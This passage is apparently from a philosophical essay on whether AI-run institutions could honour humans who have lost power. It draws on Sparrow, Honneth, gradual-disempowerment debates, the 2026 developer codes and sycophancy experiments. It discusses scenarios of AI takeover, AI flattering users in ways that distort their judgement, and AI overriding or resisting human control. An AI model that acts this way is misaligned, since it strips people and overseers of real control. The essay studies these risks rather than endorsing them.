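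A minority of philosophers think recognition need not be mutual. On their view, you recognise something whenever you respond properly to what is valuable about it, even if it does not understand what you are doing. Humans could then receive real recognition from a government whose thinking they could not follow. But Hegel was interested in what the recipient gains from recognition, and someone who cannot tell he has been recognised gains rather little.

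Philosophers also disagree about whether states and companies have intentions of their own, and so whether such institutions can recognise anyone. They broadly agree that institutions express the attitudes of the people who design them or keep them going. If the ministers had no attitudes and bowed only because humans had once written bowing into the rules, their bows would express what those humans had thought of themselves.

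### Praise that changes nothing

The German philosopher Axel Honneth (2006), in *Anerkennung als Ideologie* ("Recognition as Ideology"), worries that praise people gladly accept can make them compliant without force. A slave whose owner admired his loyalty could take pride in it and become easier to control. For centuries, preachers and politicians praised good mothers, which encouraged women to stay at home. Public admiration for brave soldiers produced volunteers for the next war. Honneth thinks such praise works when it is positive and believable, and makes people feel set apart from others or from how they were seen before. A government that praised the assembly's wisdom could easily meet these conditions.

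Honneth admits that it can be hard to tell real recognition from this kind of ideology. The owner's esteem may have given the slave some self-respect and even helped him become more independent inwardly. Honneth looks for evidence in what institutions do next. Those that really recognise people in a new way change laws, political representation or the distribution of goods, while those whose recognition is ideological promise something that the existing order cannot provide.

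Honneth's main example is modern employers who call their workers "entrepreneurs" of their own labour. The word suggests initiative and independence, but working conditions stay the same, and the workers have to feign a flexibility their training hasn't prepared them for. Honneth adds that a gap between promise and practice may only be a delay, because institutions can take a long time to change.

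The assembly's position depends on what the ministers have promised. If they call it sovereign, the title is ideological by Honneth's test, because no law gives the assembly the authority that the word implies, and the government could not provide that authority without giving up its own. On Honneth's account, it would be better for the ministers to honour humans only as their creators and to keep that promise with land, incomes and rights that humans can enforce.

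The government's motive matters too. Honneth thinks an act is recognition only if its main purpose is to affirm the other person. Someone who wants to play chess with you every week probably thinks well of your mind, but mainly wants a game, so the invitation isn't recognition. A government that bowed to humans to keep them quiet would fail the same test, and so would a state that kept a king only as insurance against a crisis.

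### Freedom and the eyeball test

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit gives a more exact account of domination, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to take account of the interests and opinions of those affected. So a government can tax people without dominating them if they can effectively contest what it does.

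The imagined government dominated the assembly even before it flooded the valley, because it could ignore any of the assembly's votes. That would have been true even if it had spared the valley and had followed every vote for the previous hundred years.

Under Pettit's informal "eyeball test" for domination, free citizens can look one another in the eye without having to bow and scrape. In the assembly, the ministers bow to the members, but the members have more reason to worry about what the ministers think of them than the other way around. A member who hopes for a new bridge in her district might cut the harshest paragraph from her speech about the valley.

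In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied Pettit's ideas to AI. He began with Marvin Minsky's remark, published in 1970, that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow argues that it would not be enough to make powerful AI friendly, which is what many people who worry about it have concentrated on.

1. A superintelligent AI, one far abler than humans at almost everything, could interfere in human lives, and humans could not stop it.
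2. Anyone who can interfere at will dominates the people affected, however kind their motives.
3. People who live under domination are not free.
4. Humans living under a superintelligent AI would therefore be unfree even if it were friendly.

A pet may be free to roam the house, but only for as long as its owner allows it. Sparrow calls the condition of humans under the AI slavery. He expects that they would try to please it, much as dogs please the people who feed them, and would find it hard to make plans while wondering how it might react.

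One proposal Sparrow considers is that humans decide what they want and leave the AI to carry it out. He replies that a government leaves its citizens free only if it has to stop when they remain unconvinced, and that their final means of stopping it is to overthrow it. Humans could not overthrow a superintelligence. Another proposal is that the AI's makers guarantee it would never want to harm anyone. He accepts that this case strains our ideas of freedom and possibility, but thinks humans would still be at the mercy of a machine that could harm them if it wanted to.

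Sparrow allows an exception only for an AI designed so that it could never want to act against human interests. He doubts that anyone could build such an AI, or that it would count as a genuine agent. A fixed idea of what was good for humans might also turn out to be wrong. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real risk, we have strong reason to halt the research that might produce it. He concedes that there might be circumstances in which humans should agree to become an AI's pets, but calls the prospect "threat rather than promise".

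Sparrow and Confucius use animals to make different points. For Confucius, an old mother differs from the family dog because her son reveres her. But Sparrow's argument implies that, even if he reveres her, she is as unfree as the dog if she cannot leave and he can stop feeding her whenever he likes.

### Power that cannot be used at will

The government would have less arbitrary power if something could stop it. Suppose an independent digital court could block the reservoir until the ministers had properly answered the assembly's objections, and the ministers could not dismiss its judges. The assembly still could not decide what happened to the valley, but the ministers could no longer flood it just because they wanted to. Darwall and Pettit would judge the possible arrangements differently.

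| What the government does after the vote | Does it respect the members in Darwall's sense? | Are they free from domination in Pettit's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Bows and floods the valley | No | No |
| Bows, answers their objections and floods the valley | Yes, if the answers are sincere | No |
| Spares the valley, although it could have ignored the vote | Yes, if it accepts that they were entitled to demand this | No |
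| Floods the valley only after an independent court has accepted its answers | Yes, if the answers are sincere | Possibly, if they can rely on the court |

Sparrow could object that the court and the ministers might join forces against the humans. But the army and the police could do the same to citizens in a human democracy, and any large group of neighbours could overpower one person. If the mere possibility of such an alliance were enough for domination, nobody would ever have been free, so a useful account of domination has to consider how difficult the alliance would be.

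In a human democracy, it is difficult to turn the state against its citizens, partly because soldiers and police officers have families among them and because the government needs people to work and pay taxes. Digital judges might have no comparable reason to side with humans. They would have to be independent for other reasons, such as different goals or makers, and humans would have to be able to tell that they remained so. A court of digital judges therefore answers Sparrow in principle, but it might not work in practice.

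### Children, patients and small states

People can also have dignity while they depend on others. A young child cannot overrule her parents, and a patient under anaesthetic cannot supervise the surgeon, but we do not think either has less worth than other people. Liechtenstein has had no army since 1868 and could not defend itself against a large neighbour, but it has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly, the same as China.

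Waldron thinks that rules protecting dignity are especially important for people who are completely at the mercy of others, such as prisoners and hospital patients. For children, he borrows from John Locke, who wrote that they are not born in a full state of equality but are born to it. Waldron compares them to the heirs of an aristocratic title, whose present status reflects the rank they will hold.

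These examples show that someone can be dependent and still have dignity, but not that dependence is harmless. The child will grow up, and a court can remove her from cruel parents. The patient agreed to the operation and can sue the surgeon. A state that invaded Liechtenstein would have to deal with other states. In each case the dependence is temporary or limited, or someone else can step in. Humans under a far more capable government would not grow out of their dependence and might have nobody else to turn to.

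People with severe lifelong disabilities are a closer comparison, because many of them will always need others to make important decisions for them. Waldron accepts that any account of dignity has to cover them, but his comparison with heirs does not fit someone who will never take up the title. If they have the same worth as everyone else, as most people now believe, then equal worth cannot depend on being able to govern oneself, and humans would not lose it by losing power. But carers of people with severe disabilities usually have to answer to relatives, inspectors and judges, and we would be alarmed if they did not.

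Sparrow's argument shows that humans under a friendly superintelligence would be unfree, which is a serious loss, but it does not show that they would have no dignity.

### Whether the bow is genuine

So far the ministers have been able to give sincere answers and to mean their bows. van der Rijt and colleagues deny that present chatbots can do either. They argue that respect involves an attitude as well as behaviour, so recognition has value only when it is genuine. A chatbot can produce the words "I'm sorry" but cannot be sorry. (They were writing in early 2025, and describe it as by far the dominant view that language models have no beliefs or feelings.)

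One of their examples is a complaint to a train company. A passenger whose journey went badly may want a refund, but she also wants someone to acknowledge that the company treated her badly. A chatbot can give her the refund and the words of an apology, but it cannot form an opinion about whether she had a reason to complain. A bored human at the helpdesk may not care either, but he is capable of caring.

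Van der Rijt and colleagues argue that people violate their own self-respect when they treat a chatbot as an equal. People normally accept each other's authority to make demands. If you accept the authority of something that cannot accept yours, you are submitting to it. They compare this to the legend that the Roman emperor Caligula planned to make his horse Incitatus a consul. Senators who had to ask the horse's opinion would have humiliated themselves, because the horse could not have respected them in return.

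They do not object to every use of a chatbot. Asking for the weather in Oslo is harmless, because the user does not assume that the chatbot has any judgement. Asking it to rearrange a week so that the user does not neglect their family for work is more doubtful, because that requires judging what counts as neglect. Companion chatbots are their most extreme case. They accept that these may relieve loneliness, but think that putting one's interests above one's dignity is a typical failure of self-respect.

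If the ministers in the imagined country were like these chatbots, their bows would have no value as recognition, though the reservoir would supply just as much water. Members who bowed back and sincerely asked for the ministers' opinion would be in the same position as the senators with the horse.

The claim that recognition has to be genuine is more convincing than the claim about self-respect. Someone who asks a chatbot how to rearrange her week may be relying on it as she would on a good reference book, without thinking it has any right to tell her what to do. Van der Rijt and colleagues allow that thanking a toaster is harmless play, but they think it becomes degrading when someone insists that you do it and sound as if you mean it. That suggests the person who insists is responsible for much of the harm. A constitution that made humans exchange courtesies with mindless ministers would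 be open to this objection, but a human who chose to say good morning to one would hardly degrade herself.

### If the ministers are moral agents

A moral agent can understand a demand, act on it because it is justified, and be held responsible for failing to do so. Van der Rijt and colleagues leave open whether some future AI system could be a moral agent. If the ministers were moral agents, their bows could be sincere, and a member who complained about the valley would be speaking to someone who could recognize that her complaint was justified.

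The ministers could then insult her as well. Van der Rijt and colleagues note that, on the usual view, something outside the moral community cannot offend anyone's dignity. If mindless ministers ignored the vote and flooded the valley, this would be more like a natural disaster, although the humans who put them in charge might deserve blame. But ministers who understood the members' objections and did not bother to answer them would be treating the members with contempt.

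Moral agency would also change what humans owed the ministers. Darwall's kind of respect is mutual and does not depend on ability, so a minister a thousand times cleverer than a member would have the same basic authority to make demands as she did. It might demand that she stop calling it a machine, or explain why only humans can sit in the assembly. She would owe it an answer. Humans could not claim permanent precedence over such minds simply because they were persons, since the ministers would be persons too. They would need another reason, such as having created them. (Whether humans would wrong such minds by making them deferential is a further question.)

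None of this would end the domination. Pet owners are moral agents, yet their pets are still subject to their will. But moral agents can decide to limit their own power. If the ministers respected the members and understood why domination was bad for them, they would have a reason to give up the power to override the assembly, at least on matters such as where people may live. If they did so irreversibly, the members would be able to save the next valley, and the assembly would no longer be merely ceremonial.

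## Where the comparison between monarchs and future humans holds and fails

In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, asks how a king who starts out with absolute power, owning everything, becomes a figurehead with hardly any room to manoeuvre and a very small share of the wealth. The puzzle matters because many people assume that humans will be safe as long as they own the machines.

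Duvenaud's other example is the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet the new wealth largely went to other people. As he understands it, they ended up a little poorer in absolute terms. Exceptions included the Duke of Bridgewater, who built a canal to carry his own coal to Manchester, and the Grosvenor family, who grew very rich on London land. But aristocrats as a class lost their dominance, despite starting out rich and well informed.

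### How owners could become figureheads

*Position*, the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, separates two ways humans influence large institutions. One is explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The other is implicit, because institutions that depend on people's work have to suit people to some extent. British monarchs had both kinds of influence. Once they could not govern without Parliament's money, their explicit powers stayed in the law but were no longer much use.

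Duvenaud thinks voters could lose power as monarchs did. Politicians would rely more and more on AI advice, which at first would help them represent people better. Voters afraid for their jobs would elect parties that promised to keep humans in charge, but competition with other countries would leave those parties no workable way to do it. People would still choose the government, but their choice would matter less and less.

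He expects this to be comfortable for a while, perhaps a long one. Goods and services would be cheap, and people would enjoy luxury apartments while the machine economy grew to hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's. The danger comes when land, energy or something else runs short. A few dozen humans living on an acre might then look "criminally decadent", because the same resources could run millions of virtual minds. Humans would be the "useless head of state" of an economy they did not understand, and he is not sure anyone would keep respecting their property.

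Duvenaud admits that he has no conclusive argument against humans collecting a small rent forever. Even so, he thinks there is a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. He thinks humans will most likely lose some of their influence gradually, then lose the rest to AI systems that pursue the wrong goals or to a much faster takeover. So he doesn't expect the figurehead stage to last.

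### Whether all humans would lose power

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) doubts that every human would become a figurehead. The post consists of rough notes he wrote after a couple of days with the paper. His main argument assumes that developers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what the people in charge of them want.

1. If human work is worth nothing, income goes to the owners of capital.
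2. Humans own the capital, and AIs can invest it for them.
3. Humans also run the leading states and AI companies, and truthful AI advisers would warn them if they were about to lose control.
4. A small number of humans would therefore keep their power, even if everyone else lost theirs.

Davidson guesses that a future in which alignment is solved but all humans are disempowered is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If he is right, a few people would resemble kings who still governed, and everyone else would resemble their subjects.

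Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied in the comments that formal power can stop conferring real power. His example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, which descends from bodies that collected customs for the king in the thirteenth century. The king once had a say in the duties and could spend the money. Taxes are still collected in the monarch's name, but the monarch no longer decides much about them. Kulveit thinks the person nominally in charge of a large institution is often closer to its servant. If a government's AIs work for the state as a whole, officials will end up signing whatever the AIs produce. If they work for one president, the country has become a dictatorship, and he expects citizens and the rest of the state to resist that.

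Davidson asked in return why the people in office would not see this coming and change the AIs' goals. A president might indeed be able to have an AI retrained, whereas no king could change his customs officers' loyalties. But retraining would help only if those in office still understood the systems well enough to know what to change.

Humans who kept a reserve power to overrule digital ministries might still lose it in practice. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* describes how this can happen. When a central body does things for people, they have less reason to learn how it works or to use the powers they still have. Older research on automation found something similar. A 1995 study by Endsley and Kiris, listed in Collins's *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (2026), found that operators who had left a task to a machine had more trouble noticing its errors and stepping in than people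 who did the task by hand. Humans overseeing digital ministries would be in those operators' position. Collins also lists a 2026 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found conversations with the AI model Claude that undermined users' autonomy, and signs that the potential for this was growing. That study concerns individual users, so it is weak evidence about governments.

The advisers could also fail by flattering the people they serve, as courtiers did with kings. Davidson's best case against his own view is that customers might prefer AIs that flatter them, and companies might stop offering truthful ones on awkward subjects, so nobody would hear the warning. He found this case more convincing than he had expected, but still thinks the outcome is unlikely because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it.

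He also questions whether handing over decisions would be a loss. He argues that humans are selfish and often incompetent, and that AI that shared their goals might achieve more of what they want. To him, keeping humans in charge could be like letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions. That may be a sound argument for delegation, but only if humans can take the decisions back.

### Force and drift

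Another commenter on Davidson's post replied to Kulveit that the example of kings does not really support his argument, because kings lost their power through bloodshed rather than a subtle process. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II was deposed, and the American colonies won their independence by war. After that, kings agreed to Parliament's requests because they wanted to keep their castles and their lives. In a true parallel, AIs would seize some countries by force and the others would then surrender, which is the ordinary story of an AI takeover.

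The commenter is right that force reduced the monarchy's power in 1649 and 1688. But nobody was threatening George I when he stopped attending cabinet, and no army made Queen Anne's successors give up the veto. These peaceful changes came after the violent ones had shown that the monarch would lose a fight, so Britain is not an example of an absolute ruler losing all power through gradual change alone.

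Kings are also an imperfect comparison because Members of Parliament wanted the king's power and worked to get it, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment* humans can lose influence without any AI trying to take it. The aristocrats are a better example. Most manufacturers were trying to make money and had no plan to displace the landowners, but they displaced many of them anyway. The objection about bloodshed does not apply to that case. If humans lost power in the same way, resistance might never seem necessary.

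### Advocates that kings could not buy

The same commenter accepts that persuasion played a part in the decline of kings. Most people were commoners, so most of the best writers were commoners too, or at least not great nobles. Some rulers sincerely came round to their arguments. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, although he was often hostile to it, because he was far wittier than the few humorists on its side.

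Humans might not have this problem. Suppose 1% of the AIs producing books, films and jokes work for groups that favour humans, and the other 99% favour giving power to AIs. If 1% is enough to make work that is nearly as entertaining as possible, both sides' work will be about equally entertaining, and people will probably prefer the side that flatters them. The commenter also hopes that AI advocates will persuade humans to give up power only where that is the right choice, but calls this idealistic.

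This argument depends on persuasion reaching a ceiling. If material keeps getting more persuasive as more AIs work on it, the side with 99% wins. The argument also concerns only what humans believe, and a population could be convinced that it ought to govern yet have no means of making digital institutions agree. Flattery could also do harm, since people who hear every day that they are sovereign may be slow to notice that they are not.

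### The heirs of the aristocrats

Some people accept the forecast but do not find it alarming. In a January 2025 reply to *Gradual Disempowerment* on an online forum, Matthew Barnett pointed out that economic growth has often reduced the relative power of particular groups. The Industrial Revolution weakened the aristocracy, and hardly anyone now thinks that was bad. He suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might also be good from an impartial standpoint.

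The argument can go further, because most people have never had much power to lose. If a bus driver resigns, the company hires another. Her vote will almost certainly never decide an election, and she had no say in how the internet developed. She may still have a good life, with family, friends and an allotment, and it is not obvious why she should mind whether the distant decision-makers are human. Many descendants of aristocrats also live well without a seat in the House of Lords, and they have antibiotics, which their powerful ancestors lacked.

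But the bus driver, though powerless on her own, has power together with other people. If all the drivers stopped work, it would disrupt the city that same morning, and a government that lost the votes of people like her would fall. Duvenaud worries about people losing this collective power, which the bus driver may never have thought about because she has always had it.

The aristocrats' heirs benefited from the new wealth because the people who overtook them had the same bodies and many of the same needs. Everyone else wanted antibiotics, for example, so the heirs got them as well. The best work in a machine economy might go into things of no use to any human. Such an economy might also produce better medicine with little effort, but only if someone wanted it to.

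### Point by point

| | Monarchs who lost power | Humans under digital institutions |
|---|---|---|
| What they keep at first | Legal powers, property and rank | Much the same |
| What weakens them | Others stop needing their money and protection | Institutions stop needing their work |
| Who gains | Politicians who sought power | Perhaps minds that never sought it |
| How many there are | One family | Billions |
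| Who honours them | Other humans | Mostly minds abler than they are |
| What they can fall back on | Ordinary citizenship | No wider human society with power |
| Who could enforce a settlement | Courts, voters or other states | Digital courts or rival digital institutions |

The comparison holds best for the way authority leaves. It is much weaker on what happens afterwards.

A country can treat a royal family as special because it has only one, but billions of people cannot all be special to one another. Experiments by Anderson and Hildreth suggest that raising everyone's status together does little for anyone's happiness. Humans could still be rare among minds, making up about 0.1% of the population if there were a thousand digital minds for every human. Whether that would please them depends on whether they compared themselves with digital minds or with their human neighbors.

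A monarch also stays popular partly by saying very little, as Barber's account of the exemplar implies, whereas billions of humans would keep disagreeing in public about religion, land and one another. Duvenaud thinks money would make this worse. He compares people living on payments from a fixed fund to baby birds cheeping for food, because whatever one gets, another loses. He concedes that humans could also argue together for a larger fund. Their numbers would help them in one respect, because nobody could evict billions of people in three hours, as Feng's soldiers evicted Puyi from his palace.

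Bagehot valued an experienced monarch's memory, but digital minds could keep a perfect record of every past government. Humans would have to offer something else, most likely knowledge of what they want for themselves. That knowledge might be very valuable to institutions that cared what humans want, but an institution that could reliably predict people's answers would have less reason to ask them.

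The gap in ability between humans and digital minds also changes what the honour is worth. George V could follow Asquith's reasons for refusing him and could have argued back. If humans cannot follow the reasons they receive, they have to trust that the courtesy is sincere.

A king who loses his throne can become an ordinary member of a society that humans still run, and several former Indian princes went on to win elections. A commenter on Davidson's post makes a similar point about money. Someone who loses her savings but can still work will not starve, while a pensioner who loses his pension might. Humans who were no longer useful would all be in the pensioner's position at once, with no working relatives to support them. Digital institutions could offer them equal citizenship, but if votes were also equal, humans would be 0.1% of the electorate and would win few elections.

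The settlements with Puyi and the Indian princes failed once the people who could change the terms no longer had a reason to keep them. To keep a similar settlement, humans would need a court or faction of digital minds that benefited from enforcing it. Such a group could exist, because digital minds may own property themselves and worry that theirs would be taken next. Humans would still be in a weaker position than a British king, whose supporters can vote.

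### What humans could bargain for

In the first game of Ginsburg and colleagues, a side with no chance of winning can keep at most what the winner would lose by fighting. Suppose digital institutions would lose 10 units, in disruption and lost trust, by overriding humans. Humans hold land worth 5 units to the institutions, so the institutions would gain nothing by taking it. Then the economy grows, land becomes scarce, and the same land is worth 50. Humans hold no more than before, but the institutions would now gain 40 by seizing the land. By bargaining, humans could expect to keep no more than a fifth of its value.

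This is the game's version of Duvenaud's acre, and it explains how humans might be safe for a century and then lose that safety. The answer would change if digital minds also stood to lose more by overriding them. If every digital owner saw the seizure of human land as a threat to its own, the potential loss might grow with the economy and humans might keep everything. Much therefore depends on whether digital minds think of human property as the same sort of thing as theirs.

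In the game, the two sides also fight when one of them overrates its chances by enough. British monarchs had about three centuries to learn how weak they had become. AI abilities could change within a few years, and humans might judge their chances by systems that were already out of date. A side that foresees a steep decline also has a reason to act before it is too weak. Sparrow also argues for acting early, by halting research that might produce superintelligence, although his argument is based on freedom rather than bargaining.

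Humans might make themselves useful again as mediators between rival digital factions. Ginsburg and colleagues call constitutional monarchy a "stakes-reducing device", and such factions might also want to lower the stakes between them. A commenter on Davidson's post suggests that medieval kings survived because lords who were all subject to the crown could settle their disputes with relatively little bloodshed. Humans would have one real qualification for this role, since no faction would fear them.

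However, supporting humans as mediators would have to take fewer resources than the fighting they could be expected to prevent. That condition is hard to meet because the factions could build their own mediator, and humans would then be worth supporting only for the crises that they could settle but the built mediator could not.

Factions of digital minds might sometimes have reason to prefer a human mediator. Each faction could suspect the other of tampering with a digital one, and humans might be harder to tamper with, or at least easier to check. But a losing faction could also claim to act in humanity's name, as the shogun's enemies claimed to act in the emperor's. The winners might then decide it was safer to have no humans whom a rival could claim to represent.

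## What symbolic deference from digital institutions would involve

No digital institution yet governs a country, so nobody can observe how one would show respect to the humans under it. The nearest evidence comes from documents AI developers write about how their models should treat people. Two of these, published by OpenAI and Microsoft in the autumn of 2026, are meant to keep humans in charge and have little to do with ceremony.

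### The developers' codes of 2026

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The company says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, but must stay faithful to human intent and oversight.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within what developers allow.

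*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an example from the new text in which a user is about to send an angry email. The model may point out that he could regret it, but it may not treat its forecast of what he would decide after a night's sleep as a decision he has already made. If he still wants to send the email, it gets sent. This is real deference, because the user gets his way when he and the model disagree. The model must also support people who want to correct it or shut it down, and tell them when it disagrees with a decision.

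OpenAI's *Our approach to the model spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal independently. If a model used OpenAI's idea of the good to decide which instructions to obey, the company would become a judge of morality for everyone who used the model.

Microsoft published its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026. Its overriding aim is that "humans must retain meaningful control over AI" (Tilo, 2026, *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*). *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the company's models may not resist correction or shutdown by authorised people or expand the goals their operators gave them, and that any AI system they pass work to must also obey shutdown instructions. The models must also communicate in ways humans can understand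 and count any breach of the code as a failure (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). Microsoft planned to revise the draft after a public consultation and to use it from 2027.

Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes. The documents also protect the authority of particular humans. OpenAI's managers can rewrite the Spec, and a paying developer can direct a model within it. But a woman who has never used ChatGPT has no say over what it does, although the rules on harm are meant to protect her. So a code can keep humans in charge and still leave most people with no more power than Davidson expects.

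Neither company proposes to honour humans in place of obeying them. The closest statement comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whom Tilo quotes. He expects AI to become able to do most tasks, and wants people to keep their agency when it does and to "enshrine an intrinsic value to being human". Honours might help enshrine that value, but they would not preserve anyone's agency.

### Approving what one cannot assess

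Microsoft's draft also predicts that superintelligent systems will outperform people at most tasks in the next decade, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026). The people who are supposed to keep meaningful control would then be supervising work better than their own, and they might not know when to stop it even though they still could.

Programmers already face a mild version of this. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asks permission before it changes a file or runs a command. In March 2026, the company reported that users approved 93% of these requests. Users may be approving requests without considering them, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to tell.

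Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 50 would do damage. One supervisor reads them carefully and refuses 70, including 45 of the damaging ones. Another is bored and refuses 70 at random, which on average stops three or four of the damaging ones. Unlike the careful supervisor, the bored one holds the title without controlling the agent. Both approve 93% of requests, so nobody can tell them apart without knowing which requests were damaging.

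Researchers can test whether people catch errors in AI advice by inserting some themselves. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose, with advice from a language model that they were free to ignore. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI, which taught them to be wary of such advice. For half of them, the researchers put mistakes into the advice on three cases. These doctors did not accept all the bad advice, but they scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for those who got sound advice. The study was small and used written cases, and doctors might take more care with real patients.

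Experienced users sometimes supervise differently. Anthropic found in February 2026 that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% as they gained experience. But experienced users also interrupted it more often while it was working. Instead of approving each step, they watched for trouble, which is a sensible way to supervise as long as they can recognise it.

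Someone who signs without understanding may also get the blame. The anthropologist M. C. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. In both, the design of the system helped cause the operators' mistakes.

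In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been watching a television programme on her phone. But her job was to monitor a car for hours when she rarely had to intervene, and people are bad at staying attentive in those conditions.

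By convention, a constitutional monarch signs official acts and ministers answer for them. Humans who signed for digital institutions would want the same protection, because otherwise they could be held responsible for decisions they had not made.

### Ants and their engineers

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines an extreme gap in understanding. He supposes that ants had somehow made humans serve their interests, as people hope to make superintelligent AI serve theirs, and writes short memoirs by the humans, each living under a different arrangement.

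In one scenario, the humans may only do things that ants would recognise. When a fungus strikes, they can lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. In another, the humans have more freedom and get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they start farming anteaters to release beside the colonies and spear. The ants would object if they could understand this, but nobody can explain it to them.

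Another memoir describes something close to ceremonial standing. The Ant Hill is sacred, and nobody may alter it. Humans have filled Mars with laboratories and spread across other planets to defend it, while the ants carry on as before, unaware that other planets exist. The ants are highly honoured, but the rule against altering the hill keeps them from living on those planets, which they might have liked to do.

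In Conitzer's scenario, the last humans try to respect what the ants would want if they understood more. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences studies the question without reaching agreement and has some ants accelerated to nearly the speed of light. It has given up asking the ants what they want. OpenAI's rule about the angry email forbids a small version of this, substituting a prediction of someone's wishes for their actual wishes.

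Unlike ants, humans can ask questions and get one AI system to check another's explanation. Conitzer allows that people who work on controlling AI may have a much smaller gap between humans and AI in mind. People can also judge ends when they cannot judge means. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can still say whether she would rather live with the pain or risk losing the leg. Her consent is real if the surgeon described the choice honestly, and an assembly could choose between ends in the same way. But whoever described the options would then have a great deal of power over the answer.

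### Flattery

A digital institution that wanted to keep humans content could tell them what they liked to hear, and recent experiments suggest this would work fairly well.

In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues tested eleven leading AI models on questions about personal behaviour and found that the models endorsed what the user had done about 50% more often than humans did. The researchers also compared flattering answers with more critical ones in two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives. Participants who got flattering answers became surer they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were keener to use it again.

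Steve Rathje and colleagues found much the same with political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people, also in 2025. A short conversation with a chatbot that agreed with them left people more extreme and more certain in their views, and raised their opinion of their own intelligence and empathy. They preferred it to a chatbot that challenged them, and thought only the challenging one was biased.

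These were brief encounters, and people may tire of flattery or learn to discount it. They do notice when it is overdone. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because users complained that it praised almost anything.

Subtler flattery is the more serious problem for ceremonial standing. The German hospital patients noticed elderspeak and disliked it, but the people in these experiments enjoyed the flattery and took it for good judgement. A government that surveyed humans to find out which courtesies they liked best might therefore drift towards flattering them, and its survey results would look good. In Darwall's terms, it would be managing people's moods instead of answering their claims.

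Rathje and colleagues also found that people enjoyed the chatbot mainly because it validated them, while their opinions became more extreme mainly because it chose facts from one side. If so, an institution could be warm to people without misleading them, provided it also gave them the other side's facts. The revised Model Spec has a similar default, under which the model may argue for one side if the user asks, but should not do so merely because the user seems to want it.

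### Teaching AI to revere its parents

The publisher Nicolas Berggruen would like AI to care about people, which flattery does not require. In *How Do You Plan To Raise Your Super-intelligent Child?*, he proposes that people think of AI systems as their children and instil filial piety in them. He cites Confucius's remark that people also feed dogs and horses, so they must give their parents more than food.

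Berggruen's practical aim is for a superintelligent AI to see itself as part of humanity and not to regard humans as a disposable nuisance. Even an AI that no longer needed its makers would sometimes turn to them for wisdom, as grown children turn to their parents. He has in mind loyalty from AI as a whole to the human species, since most humans will never have built anything that could be grateful to them.

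Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, respond to this kind of hope with a three-step argument in *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book.

1. Children's care for parents depends on an unusual evolutionary history. Almost all mammals and birds look after their young, but in only a few species do the young look after their parents. Humans had long childhoods and lived in groups where the old passed on knowledge and helped with grandchildren, so families whose members cared for the old left more descendants.
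2. AI systems have no such history, and training on human writing would not reliably supply what it produced.
3. If training did produce something like filial feeling, it would probably be a distorted version, and that could be terrible for humans.

The third step rests on a comparison with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but gave them desires for things that only correlated with doing so. An AI trained to love humans as its parents might likewise end up caring about something similar but different. It might keep humans alive against their will, or stop them from reproducing and make the last generation modestly comfortable while it took the rest of the universe for itself.

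The evolutionary point works best against people who expect filial love to develop without teaching. Berggruen wants to teach it, and Confucians also thought it had to be taught, which is partly why they cared so much about ritual. But human teachers start with a child who is already disposed to become attached to them, and nobody knows how much the teaching depends on that disposition.

Any value that people try to train into AI could be distorted, including the faithfulness in OpenAI's Spec, but filial piety seems easy to distort. Loving sons and daughters sometimes move a parent into a nursing home against her wishes or hide her car keys, even though they are the same species and can often guess what she would say. An AI that revered humans without listening to them could override everyone's wishes in the same way.

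### What deference costs the one who defers

So far the costs have all fallen on humans. If digital minds have moral status, making them deferential might wrong them too.

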